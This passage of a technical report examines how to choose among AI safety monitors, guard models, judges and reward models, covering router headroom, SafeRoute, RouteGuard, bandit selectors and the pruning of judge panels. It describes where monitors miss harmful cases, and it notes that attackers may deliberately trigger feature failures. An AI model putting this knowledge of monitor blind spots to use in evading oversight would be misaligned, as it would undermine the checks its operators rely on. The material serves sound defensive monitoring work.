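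The highest fractions come from outside AI monitoring. In *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018) report on two contests for programs that choose among solvers, mostly for hard combinatorial problems. The 2015 winner left 0.366 of the headroom open and the 2017 winner left 0.38, so both closed a little over 60%.

Those contests were unusually favourable to selectors. Most scored running time, and the best solver for a problem was often many times faster than the best solver overall. Entrants could also run several solvers in sequence and stop when one succeeded. This is harder with monitors, because a monitor's verdict seldom comes with proof that it is correct.

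Results also varied widely between the sets of problems. In 2015, the best entry left 0.04 of the gap on one set and 0.87 on another. In the 2017 set most similar to choosing among classifiers, entrants had to pick one of 30 machine-learning algorithms for each dataset, and the best entry left 0.78 of the gap. The two lowest-ranked entries of 2017 left more than twice the gap on average, which is much worse than always using the single best solver.

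Luck also affected the 2017 ranking. The winner did especially well on one set of problems, and Lindauer and colleagues reran it on that set with 1,500 different random seeds. Fewer than 0.5% of the runs matched its competition score. With the median score from those runs, it would have finished third.

Selectors among language models, usually called *routers*, have closed much less of the headroom. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on the same models and questions. In its main accuracy test, 20 small models answered questions from 15 datasets covering maths, code, logic, knowledge and emotion. The best single model averaged 68.01%, the best router 71.94% and the oracle 91.64%, so the best router closed about 17% of the headroom. One of the five routers in this test scored 61.33%, well below the best single model.

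Choosing one model for each whole dataset would have scored 73.10%, more than any of the routers. This comparison slightly favours the per-dataset choice, because Li and colleagues used the test results to make it. Still, it suggests that the routers had mostly learned to distinguish broad types of question, such as maths and code. The best router groups similar questions into 64 clusters and trains no neural network of its own.

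| Test | Single best model | Best router | Oracle | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 20 small models | 68.0% | 71.9% | 91.6% | 16.6% |
| Li and colleagues, 13 flagship models | 66.0% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 13.3% |
| *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, ARC-Challenge | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14.4% |
| *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, HellaSwag | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
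| *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, GSM8K | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, MMLU | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7.6% |

These fractions are, if anything, generous, since each row shows whichever router did best on the test.

All these routers choose among models that answer questions, and monitors may behave differently. Monitors that give yes-or-no verdicts are right by luck more often than models that write out the answer to a maths problem. The oracle selector gets credit for these lucky hits, so a real selector would close a smaller share of the headroom. But a panel of monitors can be more varied than a panel of language models. For example, a selector that could tell known jailbreaks from harmful requests rewritten as stories could use Kramár's probe for the first and the judge for the second, and might close a larger share than routers do. An operator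 can use 10% to 20% as a first guess, but has to measure the real figure on their own monitors.

### Why so much of the gap remains

Researchers have offered several explanations for why routers fall short of the oracle. Depending on the explanation, an operator would need better features, a simple table of task types, or a lower estimate of the possible gain.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau*. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and even the best trailed the oracle by more than 10 points on every benchmark. *K*-nearest neighbours, a simple method that looks up similar past questions, did about as well as any. Lu's team suggests that routers learn which models are good in general but can't tell which model will get a particular question right.

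Several of their results support this. Questions that only a few models got right were a minority on every benchmark, but accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. Routers chose models in nearly the same proportions on these hard questions as on all questions, and still favoured the model that was strongest overall. Two routers could choose different models on as many as 70% of questions and still have almost equal accuracy, because the cases where only the first router's choice was correct were about as common as those where only the second's was.

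Lu and colleagues also tried to remove the obstacle by increasing the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, using a larger model to read the questions, and training that model specifically for routing. Together, these changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points but left them 13.27 points below the oracle.

The fact that the gap is concentrated in hard questions is weaker evidence than it looks. When most models answer a question correctly, even a poor router will usually pick a correct one, so most of the gap has to come from the other questions. Those are also the questions where a correct answer from only one model is most likely to be luck. The failed attempt to improve the routers is better evidence, although it covers only routers whose sole input is the question.

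**Task type.** Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Lee gave 294 questions to 14 recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions covered seven task types, such as maths, coding and tool use, in English, Korean and Hindi. Each model answered every question twice, and Lee counted a question as right only if both answers were right. The best single model got 245 questions right and the oracle got 274. Assigning one model to each task type recovered 21 of the 29 questions separating them, and choosing by language as well recovered two more.

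The main weakness is that Lee used the same questions to choose the best model for each task type and to score that choice. With only 42 questions per type and 14 models to choose from, some of the 21 are probably luck. Each task type also came from a single dataset, so the models may have differed in how well they handled the dataset's format rather than the task.

Larger studies contradict the claim that task type explains most of the gap. Choosing one model per dataset, with hindsight, closed only 22% of the headroom for Li's small models and 16% for the flagship models. Lu's team found that the best router still trailed the oracle by 6.5 to 15.6 points within four broad types of task, each with at least 100 questions. Lee's task types are unusually different from each other, which may be why they mattered so much. For example, one tests whether a model refrains from calling a tool when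 none is suitable.

Even so, a table of task types is easy to try. The version Lee adopted, which also accounts for language and cost, got 262 questions right for $3.33 per run, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69. These figures have the same weakness, since Lee had no separate test questions.

Some of the headroom may exist only because of how researchers score the answers. When Lee repeated the run with identical settings, 5.37% of the scores changed, and the gap between the best single model and the oracle fell from 31 questions to 25. In the first run, leaving out answers that a length limit had cut off also reduced the gap, from 10.5 to 7.3 points. This comparison is rough because it leaves out different questions for different models.

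The scoring rule also affected the baseline. Across ten reasonable ways of scoring or dividing the questions, five different models came out as the single best. The fraction of headroom closed is hard to interpret when the baseline it is measured from changes this much.

However, random variation doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. Lu's team collected ten answers from each model to each of 5,000 questions, and counted a model as right on a question only if most of its answers were correct. This lowered the oracle's accuracy from 82.7% to 81.7% and its lead over the best router from 14.3 points to 13.3. But repeated runs can only remove luck that changes from run to run, and a model that picks the right option for a bad reason may pick it all ten times.

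For question-answering models, the largest part of the gap seems to be differences between models that persist when they are rerun but that no tested router can predict from the question. Better routers may predict some of them. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* points out that one router's failure doesn't prove that the prompt contains no useful information. Lu's team suggests giving routers part of a model's attempted answer, which may show that the model is struggling. For monitors, that would mean running at least one before choosing.

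### Putting an honest interval on the estimate

To check whether a selector's measured gain is real, an operator can start by holding out some of the labelled cases. The operator uses the rest to pick the single best monitor and train the selector, then tests both once on the held-out cases.

The second is to allow for the number of selectors tried. In the running example, A and B disagree on 70 harmful cases, and B is right on 40 of them. A selector that tosses a coin between the two monitors would be right on about 35. But if an operator tried 20 such selectors, the best would be right on about 43 and would seem to beat B. Testing the winner on fresh cases would show that it does no better than chance.

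*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* provides a method that needs no fresh cases to correct for choosing the best monitor. It works as follows for a 95% interval on the headroom of *k* monitors:

1. Calculate an exact binomial interval for the oracle selector's accuracy, allowing a 2.5% chance of error.
2. Calculate one for each monitor's accuracy, dividing another 2.5% equally among the *k* monitors.
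3. For the lower limit of the headroom, subtract the highest upper limit among the monitors from the oracle's lower limit.
4. For the upper limit, subtract the highest lower limit among the monitors from the oracle's upper limit.

On 300 science questions from ARC-Challenge, the measured headroom was 9.7 points. The ordinary interval was 6.6 to 13.6 points, and the corrected interval, which is deliberately cautious, was 1.6 to 18.1.

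The study used a similar calculation to estimate the gain of the best of eleven selection policies, eight of which used the same model every time. The interval for that gain began at zero on all four benchmarks and reached at least 12 points on each. With 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, the data were enough to show that there was headroom, but not that any of the eleven policies had achieved any of the possible gain.

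The third precaution is to count errors on harmful cases separately. Suppose an operator flags a case only when A and B both flag it. This rule makes 130 errors, 60 fewer than B, and closes 46% of the headroom. But it misses 80 harmful cases, twice as many as B, so the improvement comes entirely from fewer false alarms.

In the running example, the headroom on harmful cases is the 30 out of 200 that only A catches, or 15%. The standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 10% to 20%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points would require about 1,200 harmful cases, which would mean sampling about 60,000 cases at random.

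A selector's gain is even harder to establish than the headroom. Suppose a selector follows A on 10 of the 30 harmful cases that only A catches, but also on 4 of the 40 that only B catches. It then catches 6 more harmful cases than B alone, which closes 20% of the headroom on harmful cases and would be a good result for a router. But a selector no better than B would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4, in either direction, about 18% of the time. The operator would need about 600 harmful cases for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

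The fraction of headroom closed is even less certain, because its denominator, the headroom, is also an estimate. If the headroom is small, a few cases can change the fraction a lot, so it is best to also report how many extra harmful cases were caught.

The comparison requires labels only for cases where A and B disagree, because the choice between them doesn't matter elsewhere. Labelling the 320 disagreements in 10,000 cases is enough to find all 130 avoidable errors. A sample of traffic with about 600 harmful cases would contain 30,000 cases, but only about 960 disagreements to label. Estimating how many harmful cases both miss is the only step that requires labels for some of the cases where they agree.

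## Predicting which monitor to run from the features of the case

A selector that picks a monitor in advance has to predict from the case which monitor will judge it correctly. Researchers developed this kind of selector for programs that solve logic problems, and recent selectors for guard models and judges use many of the same ideas.

### SATzilla as a template

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, describe a selector for the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether a logical formula can come out true for some choice of true and false for its variables. A solver that is fast on some formulas may be dramatically slow on others. Building the selector takes eight steps, and each has a counterpart for monitors:

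| Step | SATzilla | Equivalent for monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect formulas like those it will face | Collect labelled cases from real traffic |
| 2 | Pick solvers with weakly correlated running times | Pick monitors whose errors overlap little |
| 3 | Pick features that are informative and cheap | The same |
| 4 | Compute the features and run every solver on every formula | Compute the features and run every monitor on every case |
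| 5 | Pick "pre-solvers" for the easy formulas | Pick a very cheap filter for the obvious cases |
| 6 | Pick a backup solver for formulas whose features fail | Pick a default monitor for such cases |
| 7 | Fit a model of each solver's running time | Fit a model of each monitor's chance of error |
| 8 | Drop solvers that make the whole portfolio worse | Drop monitors that do so |

When a new formula arrives, SATzilla first runs the pre-solvers for a few seconds. If they fail, it computes the features, predicts each solver's running time and runs the solver with the shortest prediction. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

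SATzilla won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze at the 2007 SAT Competition. On a mixed set of formulas, it took 159 seconds on average, compared with 389 for the best single solver.

The pre-solvers are the hardest part to apply to monitoring. One of them solved 43% of the mixed formulas within five seconds. But a fast filter's verdict, unlike a solver's solution, comes with no proof, and no later monitor will catch its misses. An operator could use the filter only on cases where it is almost never wrong, such as exact copies of prompts that a reviewer has already labelled.

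SATzilla's use of a backup solver is easier to copy. Computing the features took too long for 19% of the industrial formulas, so SATzilla sent these to the backup. Xu's team chose the backup for its performance on such leftover formulas rather than its overall record. For the mixed set, they used the solver Eureka, although March_dl04 had the best overall average. The default monitor should likewise be the one that does best on cases with missing features, such as conversations that are too long for the feature extractor or in a language it can't identify. These cases could be unusually dangerous, because an attacker may be able to cause such failures deliberately.

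For step 7, Xu's team used ridge regression, which predicts the logarithm of the running time from a weighted sum of the features and penalises large weights. A monitor's verdict is either right or wrong, so a model that outputs a probability, such as logistic regression, is more suitable.

The team also found that predictions improved with separate models for formulas that have a solution and formulas that don't. SATzilla can't know in advance which kind it is facing, so it estimates the probability and blends the two predictions accordingly. The same idea works well for monitors, because misses and false alarms have different causes and costs. For a given case, the expected cost of using monitor *m* is:

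P(harmful) × *m*'s miss rate × cost of a miss + P(harmless) × *m*'s false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose 2% of cases with similar features are predicted to be harmful. One monitor is predicted to miss 10% of the harmful cases and flag 3% of the harmless ones, while another is predicted to miss 40% and flag 1%. If a miss and a false alarm each count as a loss of 1, the expected loss per case is 0.031 for the first monitor and 0.018 for the second, so the second is better. If a miss counts as 20 instead, the expected losses are 0.069 and 0.170, so the first is better.

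### What counts as a cheap feature

*ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes features that a selector can read directly from a problem from *probing features*, which come from running a solver briefly. Probing features usually take more computation but can be more informative. For monitors, the directly readable features include the prompt's length, language and topic, and the tool that an AI agent is about to use. Probing features include a small guard model's score or internal activations.

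Bischl's team counts the time spent computing features as part of a selector's performance. Xu's team started from 84 known features and kept 48 after dropping those that took too long to compute. They allowed one second for each probe and 60 seconds in total, when a solver could run for up to 1,200 seconds. Choosing among monitors leaves proportionally less time for computing features. A small guard may take a fifth as long as a large one, and a feature that takes as long as the large guard would cancel the time saved. The rich features that need the least extra computation are activations that some model computes anyway, like those that Kramár's probes read from Gemini.

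Even the length of a response can help predict which monitor to run. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten language-model judges at the bank Wells Fargo in *Who Judges the Judge?*. One task was to score how well source documents supported a response. All the judges they examined closely did worse on longer responses, but Gemini 2.0 Flash declined much more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Long responses were often only partly supported, and Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to give these full marks. A selector that uses only response length can therefore avoid some of this judge's errors.

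### Three ways to train the choice

The selectors that *Run2Survive* (2020) uses as baselines illustrate the main options. Applied to monitors, they are:

- **Predict each monitor's error.** A separate model for each monitor estimates its chance of being wrong, and the selector runs the monitor with the lowest expected cost.
- **Classify the best monitor.** A single model learns from cases labelled with the monitor that did best on them, and names a monitor for each new case.
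- **Vote over pairs.** For every pair of monitors, a model predicts which will do better, and the selector runs the monitor that wins the most comparisons. In training, each mistake counts in proportion to what it costs.

Predicting each monitor's error makes it easy to add a monitor, because the existing models don't change. It also lets an operator change how heavily a miss counts without retraining. But much of the training effort goes into cases where the choice doesn't matter because all the monitors are right or all are wrong. Training a classifier to pick the best monitor is simplest, but Xu and colleagues, writing about solvers, object that this method usually penalises every wrong choice equally, even if the chosen solver is nearly as good as the best one.

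This objection is especially strong for monitors, because most cases are easy for all of them. In the running example, A and B give the same verdict on 9,680 of the 10,000 cases. A classifier still needs a "best monitor" label for each of these. If ties go to B, 9,870 cases have the label B and 130 have the label A. A classifier that always answers "B" is then 98.7% accurate, but it is no better than using B, the single best monitor, on every case.

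Weighting each case by how bad the wrong choice would be solves this, because ties get a weight of zero and only the 320 disagreements count. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the 70 harmful cases among the disagreements have a total weight of 1,400, and the 250 harmless ones have a total weight of 250. The harmful cases make up 22% of the disagreements but 85% of the weight, so the selector learns mainly from them.

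According to *claspfolio 2* (2014), SATzilla's developers relied on ridge regression until 2009 and then switched to voting over pairs of solvers. The 2012 version, as Kerschke and colleagues describe it, used 31 solvers and trained a cost-weighted model for each of the 465 pairs. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) reports that the pairwise version won the 2015 selection contest and that AutoFolio, a program that searches for the best selection method for a given set of problems, often picked the same approach.

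That evidence comes from solvers, whose running times can differ enormously. The closest evidence for monitors concerns *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, trained a selector to choose among four of them. Its main training target used only pairs of answers on which one reward model was right and another wrong. The selector was also trained on a second target, predicting whether each reward model would be right. On test pairs similar to the training data, the chosen model was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 89.7% without the second target. Most of the useful information apparently came from the disagreements, but the other cases helped a little.

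### SafeRoute: choosing between a small guard and a large one

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea directly to safety monitors. It used a small guard, Llama-Guard-3-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, and a large guard, Llama-Guard-3-8B, with about 8 billion. In one example, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small guard flags the exchange, but the large guard correctly passes it.

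The team measured performance by the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful cases that a guard flags and the share of its flags that are correct. On the test responses of WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, the small guard scored 0.670 and the large guard 0.709. An oracle scored 0.815 by using the large guard only where the small one was wrong and the large one was right, which was 5.27% of cases.

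SafeRoute tries to predict which cases those are. The team built it in four steps:

1. They ran both guards on labelled examples from WildGuardMix's training data. An example got the label 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large guard right, and 0 otherwise. If both guards were wrong, the label was 0, because calling the large guard would not help.
2. Examples with the label 1 were scarce, so the team had a language model write seven paraphrases of each example, and labelled the paraphrases by the same rule.
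3. They trained a small neural network, the *router*, to predict the label. Its input is the small guard's *last hidden state*, the list of numbers from which the guard produces its verdict.
4. For a new case, the large guard decides if the router's score is above 0.5, and the small guard decides otherwise.

The small guard therefore processes every case, although the router doesn't wait for its verdict. The hidden state proved essential. With features from ModernBERT, a separate text-reading model, the router instead overfitted badly, learning the training examples but doing poorly on new ones. Features from the small guard's early layers did about as badly.

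#### What the risk bound means

Lee's team also proved a limit on how far SafeRoute can fall behind the oracle:

SafeRoute's risk ≤ oracle's risk + *M* × √P(routing error)

*Risk* here is the average cross-entropy loss, which penalises a guard for giving the correct answer a low probability. A routing error is any case where the router's choice differs from the label. *M* is the root mean square of the difference between the two guards' losses, which measures how much they typically differ. If the guards always had the same loss, *M* would be zero and routing errors would do no harm. Because of the square root, halving the possible shortfall requires cutting routing errors to a quarter.

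The bound shows that a router with no errors would match the oracle, but not that a real router will come close. More training data can reduce routing errors only to the extent that the small guard's hidden state contains the information needed for routing. The bound also counts unnecessary and missed calls to the large guard equally. A router that never called the large guard would make routing errors on only 5.27% of the WildGuardMix responses, but it would be no better than using the small guard alone.

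#### Why the small guard's uncertainty is not enough

An alternative to SafeRoute is to call the large guard whenever the small guard's estimate is uncertain. Lee's team tested this with an entropy rule, which calls the large guard if the small guard's estimated probability of harm is between about 11% and 89%. Across six test sets, the rule's average F1 score for predicting the routing labels was 0.35, compared with 0.50 for SafeRoute.

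Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, did not help when applied to the small guard's probabilities. The rule's score fell to 0.26, as it called the large guard more often but not in the right cases.

The team's explanation is that the small guard's uncertainty, even if perfectly calibrated, can't show whether the large guard would do any better. In the running example, let A be the small guard and B the large one. A is wrong on 250 cases, but B corrects only 190 of them, so even a perfect alarm for A's errors would call B 60 times without getting a correct answer. A realistic alarm would also go off on many cases that A gets right, including some of the 130 where B is wrong.

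SafeRoute's only input is the small guard's hidden state, so it gets no direct information about the large guard. Its advantage comes from training labels that record where the large guard did better. Lee's team lists the lack of direct information as a limitation. When the team added the large guard's internal representations to the router's input, accuracy improved, but the system became slower than running the large guard on everything.

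#### What SafeRoute gained

The more important measure is how well the whole system separated harmful cases from harmless ones. The router's training data came from WildGuardMix, so the first two rows below are in distribution and the other four are out of distribution. All figures are F1 scores:

| Test set | Small guard | Large guard | Entropy rule | SafeRoute | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
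| WildGuardMix, responses | 0.670 | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.815 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts | 0.751 | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.785 | 0.841 |
| ToxicChat | 0.311 | 0.485 | 0.457 | 0.504 | 0.614 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.667 | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.858 |
| XSTest | 0.844 | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.932 |
| HarmBench | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.884 |

On in-distribution data, SafeRoute closed 21% and 23% of the gap between the large guard and the oracle, slightly more than the best routers that choose among question-answering models. On out-of-distribution data, it beat the large guard on two datasets and lost on two, and its average was slightly lower than the large guard's.

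SafeRoute's main benefit is therefore speed. It took 25 seconds to process the WildGuardMix prompts, compared with 51 for the large guard and 11 for the small one. On ToxicChat, it took 75 seconds, compared with 149 and 33. In both cases it took about half as long as the large guard, and it was about a fifth faster than the entropy rule.

On the WildGuardMix responses, SafeRoute had a higher F1 score than the small guard alone but caught slightly fewer of the harmful cases (64.5% compared with 66.3%). The improvement in F1 came entirely from fewer false alarms, since 84.3% of SafeRoute's flags were correct, compared with 67.8% of the small guard's. On HarmBench, SafeRoute caught more of the harmful cases (89.7% compared with 85.7%). An operator who cares most about misses would need to weight the training labels to reduce them, which SafeRoute does not do.

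One of the team's tests shows that a router can get better at predicting the labels without making better choices. Using features from a slightly earlier layer of the small guard raised the average F1 score for predicting the labels from 0.505 to 0.566. But the router then sent only 10.8% of cases to the large guard instead of 19.7%, and the average F1 score for detecting harm fell from 0.755 to 0.738.

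Lee and colleagues also warn that the router depends heavily on training data that covers the boundary between easy and hard cases. They reran every experiment after a reader reported that their code had formatted some of the small guard's inputs incorrectly. The main conclusions held, but the error had affected about 70% of the training examples. An operator who builds such a router should therefore check that each guard's inputs have the same format in training and in use.

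### Choosing among several guards or judges

With more than two monitors, a selector can learn to predict which kind of harm a case involves instead of which monitor will be right. RouteGuard, built by Mo and colleagues, does this with five small specialist guards, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router selects every specialist that should check the conversation, and the system reports all the violations they find. If the router selects none, the conversation passes as safe. The router therefore also acts as a monitor, and when it wrongly selects none, no specialist can correct the mistake.

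Training RouteGuard requires labels for the category of harm, which are more expensive than labels that only say "harmful" or "harmless". On familiar data, RouteGuard's largest version barely beat the best single guard trained on the same data, correctly judging whether a conversation was safe in 89.19% of cases against 89.17%. The difference was larger on data from two sources that RouteGuard had not seen in training, at 87.1% against 84.8%.

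The specialists were much better in some areas. The agent-safety specialist had an F1 score of 94.4 out of 100 on its own categories, compared with 80.6 for a general guard of the same size. But the general guard was slightly better on non-violent misconduct. The quality of the router also mattered. With the same specialists, a router based on similar past cases was right about safety only 71.3% of the time.

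Mo's team also replaced the specialists with five general guards that differed only in their random training seed. With these guards, a larger router brought little improvement, presumably because they were so similar that the choice of guard made little difference.

For each of their ten judges, Li's team at Wells Fargo trained a model to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's, using features such as length, readability and topic. For each new text, the system runs only the judges it expects to be most reliable and averages their scores, weighted by expected reliability. When the task was to check responses against source documents, the system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.65 for a fixed weighted combination of all ten.

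Part of this gain comes from averaging several judges, so choosing a single judge would achieve less. The method also needs human scores for training, and Li and colleagues found that only some of what it learned transferred to new subject areas.

### Learning from feedback while in use

All of these selectors need labelled data before they can start, and most also need every monitor's verdict on that data. A *bandit* algorithm can start without either. It picks a monitor, receives feedback on that monitor alone and adjusts its later choices. It has to balance using the monitor that seems best so far (*exploitation*) against trying others that might be better (*exploration*).

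A bandit also needs features of the case. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that a simple bandit without them learns only each model's average accuracy. It keeps a running estimate of how often each model is right, pooled across all questions and updated after every answer. It can therefore find the single best monitor, but not the cases where another would do better.

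Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, used a bandit with features to choose among four reward models while training a language model. For each batch of prompts, it computes a score for every reward model:

*c*ᵀ*θ* + *α*√(*c*ᵀ*A*⁻¹*c*)

Here *c* is a list of numbers summarising the prompts, and *θ* holds the weights learned for that reward model, so the first term is the predicted benefit of choosing it. *A* records the kinds of prompts on which the algorithm has already tried that model, so the second term is larger when it has tried the model on few similar prompts. The constant *α* sets how much this rule, called LinUCB, explores.

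LASeR needs no human labels to choose a reward model. The chosen reward model ranks the language model's answers, the language model trains on those rankings, and a lower training loss counts as better feedback on the choice. On three reasoning tests, language models trained with LASeR averaged 76.3%, compared with 74.9% for those trained with the reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard. Choosing reward models at random gave 74.7%, and a selector trained on labelled data gave 74.6%.

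This feedback is only loosely related to whether the reward model is right. A low loss shows that the language model easily learned the reward model's preferences, which could also happen if those preferences were consistently biased. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly address safety or bias in the choice of reward model.

Wu and Lu could not reproduce LASeR's advantage. In their experiments, LinUCB often settled on a single reward model after a few batches, and LASeR did worse than the best single reward model on all five tests. Their own system, BayesianRouter, starts from the selector described above, trained on about 50,000 human-labelled pairs of answers, and then keeps learning from the training loss. For each new pair, it draws random weights for every reward model from the range that is still plausible given the feedback so far, and picks the model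 that ranks highest under those weights. Models with little feedback have a wide range, so BayesianRouter still picks them sometimes. It beat the best single reward model on all five tests, by between 0.4 and 2.5 points.

The initial selector, trained on labelled data, helped less on unfamiliar data. On pairs similar to its training data, it was right 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single reward model, so it made 48% fewer errors. On a different benchmark, it was right 87.9% of the time, compared with 87.7%, and made only 2% fewer errors. On that benchmark's safety questions, it scored 96.2%, below the 97.6% of the best reward model for safety.

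| Selector | What it chooses | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, SafeRoute | A small or large guard | Harm labels, plus both guards' verdicts |
| Mo and colleagues, RouteGuard | Specialist guards | Labels for each category of harm |
| Li and colleagues, Wells Fargo | Several judges | Human scores, plus every judge's score |
| Nguyen and colleagues, LASeR | A reward model for each batch | Training loss only |
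| Wu and Lu, BayesianRouter | A reward model for each pair of answers | Human-labelled pairs with every reward model's verdict, then training loss |

A monitor that checks live traffic produces no training loss, so a bandit would have to learn from people's corrections. These will probably identify more false alarms than missed problems, because users complain about false alarms and reviewers mostly look at flagged cases. The bandit would therefore learn to favour lax monitors unless reviewers also labelled a random sample of the passed cases.

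## Deciding which monitors to keep and where to call them

The selectors in the previous section mostly take the set of monitors as given. An operator also has to decide which monitors to include, because running each one costs money and evaluating it requires labels. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small labelled sample to decide which judges to run on every case, which to run only on certain cases and which to drop.

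### Copies, complements and specialists

A monitor's value depends on which other monitors already run. Zhu and colleagues distinguish three roles:

- A *copy* adds nothing to what the current panel already reveals.
- A *complement* improves predictions across the whole range of cases.
- A *specialist* improves them mainly within one *slice*, a subset of cases that the operator can recognise before calling it.

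One monitor can be both a complement and a specialist, and its role can change when another monitor joins the panel.

To measure a monitor's value, take each combination of verdicts that the panel gives and find the share of labelled cases with that combination that are harmful. That share is the panel's predicted probability of harm. The panel's *risk* is the average squared difference between the prediction and the true label, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The gain from adding monitor *m* to panel *S* is the fall in risk:

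gain(*m* | *S*) = risk(*S*) − risk(*S* with *m*)

In the running example, 2% of cases are harmful. Without any monitor, the best prediction is 2% for every case, and the risk is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196.

| Panel | Risk |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.0196 |
| A | 0.0135 |
| B | 0.0117 |
| A and B | 0.0099 |

A's gain is 0.0061 if it is the only monitor, but only 0.0018 if B already runs. An exact copy of B would then have a gain of zero, because it could never distinguish between two cases to which B gives the same verdict.

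A could still be a specialist. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 cases are in Korean, and 40 of those are harmful. Both monitors flag 10 of the 40, only A flags 25, and neither flags the other 5. A also flags 10 of the 460 harmless Korean cases, and B flags none. On the Korean cases, A's gain after B is 0.032, about 17 times its gain overall. Across all 10,000 cases, A catches 30 harmful ones that B misses, and running A on only the Korean cases would catch 25 of those 30.

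The gain is never negative when the shares are exact, however correlated the monitors' errors are, because a useless verdict leaves the prediction unchanged. But if the shares are estimated from a few hundred labels, a useless monitor can seem to help and can make the predictions worse.

### The greedy procedure

Zhu's team sets aside half of the labelled cases for a final test. A quarter of the cases supplies the shares, and the remaining quarter, the validation cases, measures the gains. Starting from an empty panel, the procedure calculates this for every unused monitor:

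gain on the validation cases − *λ* × cost of the monitor

The procedure adds the monitor with the highest value if that value exceeds a threshold *τ*, then recalculates the values of the remaining monitors and repeats. When no remaining monitor's value exceeds the threshold, the panel that runs on every case is complete. The procedure then keeps that panel fixed and repeats the search within each slice to find specialists. The resulting plan lists which monitors to call on which cases, and the gains that were too small to justify another call.

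Adding monitors one at a time can miss pairs of monitors that help only in combination. The team later searched for such pairs and found one that cleared the threshold in three of ten trials on a safety dataset and in none on a dataset of response pairs.

The team set *τ* to 0.005, and its main results correspond to a *λ* of zero, so only the threshold limited the number of calls. When harm is rare, an operator needs a lower threshold, or a version of the risk that gives harmful cases more weight. In the running example, B's gain of 0.0079 clears the team's threshold, but A's further gain of 0.0018 falls short, so the procedure would stop and miss the 30 harmful cases that only A catches. The entire risk to be removed in that example is only 0.0196, whereas even the best judge left a risk of 0.118 on the team's safety dataset.

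The operator also has to be able to recognise a slice before running the specialist. "Responses that people labelled unsafe" is a useful slice for studying a judge's errors, but an operator who already had that label would not need the judge. Zhu and colleagues allow slices to be identified by metadata, the result of an automatic check, another classifier's output, or disagreement between judges that have already run. If identifying the slice requires another model call, the cost of that call counts too.

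### Routing on JailbreakBench and LLMBar

The team tested the method on eight tasks with up to seven judges each, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the labelled cases. Most judges were open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the seventh was usually the larger DeepSeek V4 Flash.

JailbreakBench contains language-model responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. Of the 298 usable responses, 149 were available for building each plan and 149 for testing it.

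| Policy on JailbreakBench | Risk | Accuracy | Judge calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best judge | 0.1183 | 83.5% | 1 |
| Selected judges, the same on every case | 0.1199 | 82.6% | 1.9 |
| Selected judges plus specialists | 0.1094 | 85.3% | 2.3 |
| All seven, using the share for each verdict combination | 0.1291 | 84.1% | 7 |
| All seven, using a fitted regression | 0.1069 | 84.5% | 7 |

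The plan with specialists nearly matched the lowest risk while using a third of the calls. The selected judges did no better than the single best judge until the plan added specialists, so the improvement came from routing.

The improvement is small, though. A difference of 1.8 percentage points on 149 cases is fewer than three cases, and the 95% intervals for the two risks overlap (0.1094 ± 0.0106 and 0.1183 ± 0.0105). The slices also came from GPT-4's verdict on whether the response was safe, which the dataset already included. That verdict is effectively an eighth monitor, and it may have given the routed plan information that the seven judges lacked. The 2.3 calls per case don't include it, so an operator who had to request it would make about 3.3.

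Routing helped most on LLMBar, where a judge decides which of two responses follows an instruction better. Some pairs are natural and others are adversarial, designed to expose judges' weaknesses. The routed plan was right on 73.3% of pairs with 3.5 calls, compared with 68.2% for the single best judge. Its risk was 0.1884, between the single best judge's 0.2180 and the 0.1804 of a regression on all seven judges. When Qwen3 or JudgeLM replaced DeepSeek, the plan again came close to the full panel's risk with about half the calls.

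But the slices on LLMBar were the benchmark's own subsets, such as "natural" and several kinds of "adversarial". Live traffic has no such labels, so an operator would have to predict from the text whether someone designed a case to mislead a judge, and would probably gain less.

A stricter threshold of 0.02 did even better on LLMBar, with a risk of 0.1834 and 74.4% accuracy from only two calls. Some of the judges that passed the usual threshold were therefore making the plan worse. On JailbreakBench, the stricter threshold left only one judge.

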